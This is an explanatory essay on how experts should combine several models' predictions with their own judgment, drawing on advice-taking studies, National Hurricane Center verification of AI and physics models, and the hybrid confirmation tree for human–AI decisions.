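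### When choosing beats averaging

Suppose two advisers estimate the same number, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let σ₁² be the better adviser's error variance (the average squared error) and σ₂² the worse adviser's. Some of their errors cancel when a person averages the two estimates, which leaves an error variance of

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / 4

Choosing the better adviser leaves an error variance of σ₁². Choosing therefore beats averaging only if σ₂² is more than three times σ₁², so the worse adviser's typical error must be more than about 1.7 times the better adviser's. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives this threshold for a person who combines their own estimate with one adviser's.

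The person also has to know which adviser is better. If one adviser's typical error is twice the other's, choosing between them is more accurate than averaging the two only if the person picks the better one more than 92% of the time.

Averaging helps less when the advisers make the same mistakes. If two advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the better adviser is more accurate than averaging once the worse one's typical error is more than 1.3 times the better one's. With one better adviser and four equally inaccurate ones, that ratio is 2.4 for independent errors but 1.4 at a correlation of 0.5. Machine learning models often share errors, so the case for averaging them is weaker than for averaging independent people.

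*Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) combines these conditions in the PAR model, named after the probability of detecting the better adviser, the difference in accuracy, and the redundancy of the two estimates. According to the model, averaging is better in most situations. Choosing is better when the difference in accuracy is large and easy to detect, especially if both advisers are biased in the same direction.

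People choose a single estimate more often than is justified. According to Bednarik and Schultze, participants in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one estimate in nearly half of cases and averaged the two in only about a fifth. In the rest, they weighted them unequally.

Weighting advisers unequally can be better than choosing one or taking a plain average. When the worse adviser's error variance is three times the better one's, choosing the better adviser and averaging the two are equally good, but giving the better adviser a weight of 75% makes the error variance a quarter lower than either. The wrong weights, however, can be worse than equal ones. If a person and an adviser are equally accurate, a plain average halves the person's error variance. If the person thinks their own error variance is a third of the adviser's and sets the weights accordingly, the variance falls by only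 37.5%. A biologist who has not yet learned how the LineageD+ models differ would probably do better to weight them equally.

### People revise their own answers too little

*Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007) tested how well people combine several opinions with their own. In the study, 170 students estimated the dates of 24 historical events from the past 300 years. They then saw two, four or eight estimates by other students and could change their answers, with a bonus for accuracy.

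The advice reduced the average error by 27% with two opinions, 28% with four and 33% with eight, so most of the benefit came from the first two. With two opinions, the average error fell from 70 years to 52.

In every group, simply taking the median of the student's first estimate and the advice gave an even more accurate answer than the student's revised one. The median is the middle value when the estimates are put in order, so one extreme estimate hardly affects it. On a yes-or-no question, the median is the majority answer.

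The students kept their first estimates in 38% to 40% of cases, though fewer than 5% of those estimates were exactly right. When they used the advice, they tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own. Discarding outliers is a good idea with five or more opinions, but outliers are the opinions furthest from the group, which may include the student's own.

In a second experiment, with 75 people and two artificial opinions per question, people gave their own first estimate an average weight of 71%, compared with 33% under equal weighting. The half who knew more about history gave their own estimates 83%, and the other half 60%. Better-informed people have some reason to rely more on themselves, but this could also lead an expert to dismiss several models that are right.

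People seem to combine opinions better when none of them is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy. In three studies in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, people estimated the calories in foods, and those who held back their own judgment used other people's opinions better and were more accurate.

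This conflicts with the earlier finding that people did better with the apartment price formula when they made their own estimate first. Answering first may make a person look closely at an unusual case, but it also gives them an answer to defend. Which effect matters more probably depends on how often the first answer is right. Most of the biologists who used LineageD+ were revising their own answers, while a less experienced biologist with no sister cell in mind would be combining the models' answers.

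### Hurricane forecasters and their models

Unlike students guessing dates, who have no special knowledge to add, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center have a great deal. The center issues the official hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. Every six hours, its forecasters predict a storm's position and maximum wind speed at several times up to five days ahead, and they can consult many models' predictions to do so.

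Most of these models are physical simulations, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. They include the American GFS, the European model and several regional hurricane models. Google DeepMind's model is learned from data, and the version below averages many runs. Consensus forecasts combine the predictions of several models. The plain consensus averages them, while a corrected consensus called HCCA weights each model by its past performance and tries to remove its biases.

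The center first used AI models in real-time operations in 2025. The track errors below, in nautical miles, are from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which scored every source on the same forecasts.

| Track error | Atlantic, 24 h | Atlantic, 72 h | Atlantic, 120 h | Pacific, 24 h | Pacific, 72 h | Pacific, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
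| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Corrected consensus | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Plain consensus | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 | 26.8 | 64.7 | 128.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| European model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| American GFS | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

The next table gives the errors in predicted maximum wind speed (intensity), in knots. It replaces the two global simulations with HFAI, a regional hurricane model, because global simulations predict wind speed poorly.

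| Intensity error | Atlantic, 24 h | Atlantic, 72 h | Atlantic, 120 h | Pacific, 24 h | Pacific, 72 h | Pacific, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Corrected consensus | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| Plain consensus | 9.6 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| HFAI | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |

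The forecasters beat the plain consensus in 11 of these 12 comparisons, for example by 18% on Atlantic tracks at 72 hours. Their lead over the corrected consensus was smaller, and they did worse than it in five of the 12. Over 2023–2025 as a whole, official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the consensus forecasts, including the plain one.

The forecasters' larger lead over the plain consensus in 2025 may be partly due to their access to DeepMind's predictions. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article by the Florida television station Local 10, describes the corrected consensus models as blends of physics-based models.

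DeepMind's track forecasts were better than the official ones at most lead times. Cangialosi and colleagues say that it slightly outperformed the forecasters in the Atlantic up to 72 hours, but at 72 hours its error was 18% smaller. "Slightly" makes more sense on the center's scale of skill, which measures how far a forecast reduces the error of a baseline that knows only past storms and the current storm's motion:

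skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline's error at 72 hours was 293.5 nautical miles, so the official forecast had a skill of 72% and DeepMind's had 77%.

In hindsight, forecasters would have done better to copy DeepMind's model for many of their track forecasts. But the model was new and had no long record at the center, and forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive in time. The evidence is also limited because it comes from one season. DeepMind's model had no forecasts for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five Pacific ones, and only 59 Atlantic forecasts reached 120 hours. Successive forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors.

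The best source also depends on the quantity being predicted and the season. The European model was the best individual model for Atlantic tracks over 2023–2025, but it had little or no skill at predicting wind speed. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's intensity forecasts in 2026 were as accurate as the official ones up to 6 September, and the corrected consensus was more accurate than both. A forecaster who had decided after 2025 to follow DeepMind for everything would therefore have had less accurate intensity forecasts over that period than one who used the corrected consensus.

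### What forecasters add to the models

Forecasters have newer information than many of the models. The GFS run that starts at noon, Universal Time, finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast goes out. The center therefore uses an earlier run and shifts it to match the storm's current position. Since that run started, aircraft may have measured the storm from inside. Atlantic track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate when American coastal watches and warnings were in effect, which Cangialosi and colleagues attribute to the extra observations. These observations also improve the models, so they alone don't explain why a forecaster would do better.

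Forecasters may improve on the models most when a storm intensifies rapidly, meaning that its maximum wind speed rises by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. In Atlantic cases from 2023 to 2025 where rapid intensification was happening or had been forecast, official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time. In the Pacific, official forecasts were among the most accurate up to 36 hours ahead, but some consensus and regional models did better at longer lead times.

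Official forecasts also detected a larger share of rapid intensifications than the models did, and scored higher on a measure that penalises misses and false alarms equally. The second comparison included only storms that intensified rapidly, so it leaves out false alarms about storms that never did. Even so, a forecaster who only matches the consensus on average can be valuable if they do better on the most dangerous storms.

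Average error also leaves out how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. The official four- and five-day track forecasts changed less between updates than the corrected consensus did, which helps people planning an evacuation.

Most experts who work with models don't have the advantages of hurricane forecasters, who learn within five days where a storm went. The National Hurricane Center issued 538 forecasts in its two ocean basins in 2025, each covering several future times. It publishes a comparison of the models every year, and its *Forecast Verification* page lists errors in official forecasts back to 1970. Biologists who build cell lineages may get no such feedback.

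Hurricane forecasters were already very good before they had machine learning models. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* that official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024. But no group of forecasters worked with only the consensus, which combines the models' forecasts, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from seeing the models separately.

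### A second person instead of advice

If people are poor at deciding when to follow advice, one solution is a procedure that doesn't require that decision, such as the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice in the same ten datasets in which people had tended to keep their first answers. Let p be the accuracy of each person and q the accuracy of the AI. On yes-or-no questions, and if all the judgments are independent, the tree's accuracy is

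tree = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. For a person who receives advice, accuracy is

advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

H and F are again the shares of correct and incorrect opposing advice that the person adopts. In these datasets, H was 34% and F was 20%. Tie-breakers in the same data were right in 71% of cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but in only 47% of cases where the AI was wrong and the first person was right. The table applies these rates to 100 cases, assuming that people are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate.

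| First answers | Cases | Right with advice | Right with tree, independent judgments | Right with tree, measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 14 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75.4 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

The tree gives the same answers as a majority vote of two people and one AI, but it uses the second person only when their vote could change the result. If the judgments are independent, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI isn't much more accurate than the people. If each person is 70% accurate, the AI has to be less than about 84% accurate.

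In practice, people's judgments are not independent of the AI's, because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. At the measured rates, the tree scores 79.6%, slightly less than the AI's 80%. These rates come from datasets with different accuracies, so the comparison is only an illustration, but a similar result seems to hold in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and a rough calculation from their figures gives about 77% for the tree too. Most of the tree's advantage over advice therefore seems to come from recovering correct AI answers that people rejected when given them as advice.

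In the same data, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.48, so they separated right AI answers from wrong ones only slightly better than people who received advice, whose d′ was 0.43. The criterion differed much more, at 0.63 for people who received advice and −0.31 for tie-breakers, so the tree does better mainly because it follows the AI more often. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice.

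### How strong the results for the tree are

The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets. The pooled estimate of the gain was 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Gains in individual datasets ranged from about 0.2 to 6.6 points, and the interval included zero in four of the datasets.

In 16 further comparisons from four of the datasets, the AI also explained its answers. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all on the fake hotel reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance. People with such low accuracy can't contribute much as tie-breakers, and they would have done better to follow the AI.

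Nobody in these studies made decisions using a tree. Berger and colleagues took answers that people had given without AI help and calculated what every possible pair would have decided. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI disagreed, and might be more careful or try to guess which answer was the AI's.

In the example above, the person and the AI disagree on 38 of 100 cases, so the tree needs 138 human judgments instead of 100. At the measured rates, it gets about four more answers right than advice, or roughly nine extra judgments for each extra correct answer. Across the ten datasets, the share of cases the second person had to judge ranged from 20% (expert diagnoses during colonoscopies) to 49% (hotel reviews).

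The tie-breaker should be the better performer of the two people where possible. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, low performers did 17 points better with a high-performing tie-breaker than with AI advice, and high performers did 5.6 points better. With a low-performing tie-breaker, both groups did slightly worse than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and ask a senior doctor only about the disagreements.

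A tool with several models could use their combined vote as the AI's answer. With three independent models that are each 70% accurate, the vote would be nearly as accurate as the AI in the example. For LineageD+, one biologist would pair the cells without seeing the predictions, and a second would settle the pairs where the first disagreed with the software. If they disagreed as often as in the example, the second biologist would judge about 12 of the 32 pairs in the first round of a 64-cell embryo. Skilled biologists are scarce, and none of the ten datasets included several models, so it is unclear whether the extra work would be worthwhile.

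### When to show the separate predictions

A vote or an average is a sensible default when the expert knows nothing about the case that the models don't. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants probably did worse than the majority of their AI advisers, and the students did worse than the median. The 2024 meta-analysis found that people have more to contribute when they are already better than the AI.

Experts should see the separate predictions if they have information that the models lack and can use it to decide between the predictions. For example, a biologist may see that a cell belongs to a later generation than the models assume. A forecaster with new measurements from an aircraft can check which model has the storm's current strength right.

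An average can also hide the most important part of a disagreement. If half of the models predict that a hurricane will hit the coast and the other half predict that it will turn out to sea, the average may be a path between the two that is unlikely under every model. People on the coast need to know about both possibilities. A majority vote can hide disagreement too, because a vote of three to two produces the same answer as five to none.

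The time an expert spends on a disagreement is easier to justify when mistakes have serious consequences. A developer could keep the combined answer as the default and show the separate predictions only when the models disagree, but the expert would miss the errors that all the models share. Checking a random sample of unanimous cases would show how common those errors are.

The tree may also be a poor choice if the AI's mistakes are much more harmful than people's, for example because it misses cancers while the doctors mostly raise false alarms. In the example of 100 cases, people with advice adopt about three wrong answers from the AI and reject 16 correct ones. With the tree, both numbers are about seven. If adopting a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, advice is better despite its lower accuracy.

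Someone may also have to be accountable for the decision. Berger and colleagues point out that people can bear legal and ethical responsibility and algorithms can't, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. The tree meets part of this need because at least one person always supports the final answer. But that person may never have seen why the other person or the AI disagreed. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis to a patient would have good reason to look at the dissenting predictions, preferably after writing down their own answer so that it stays independent.
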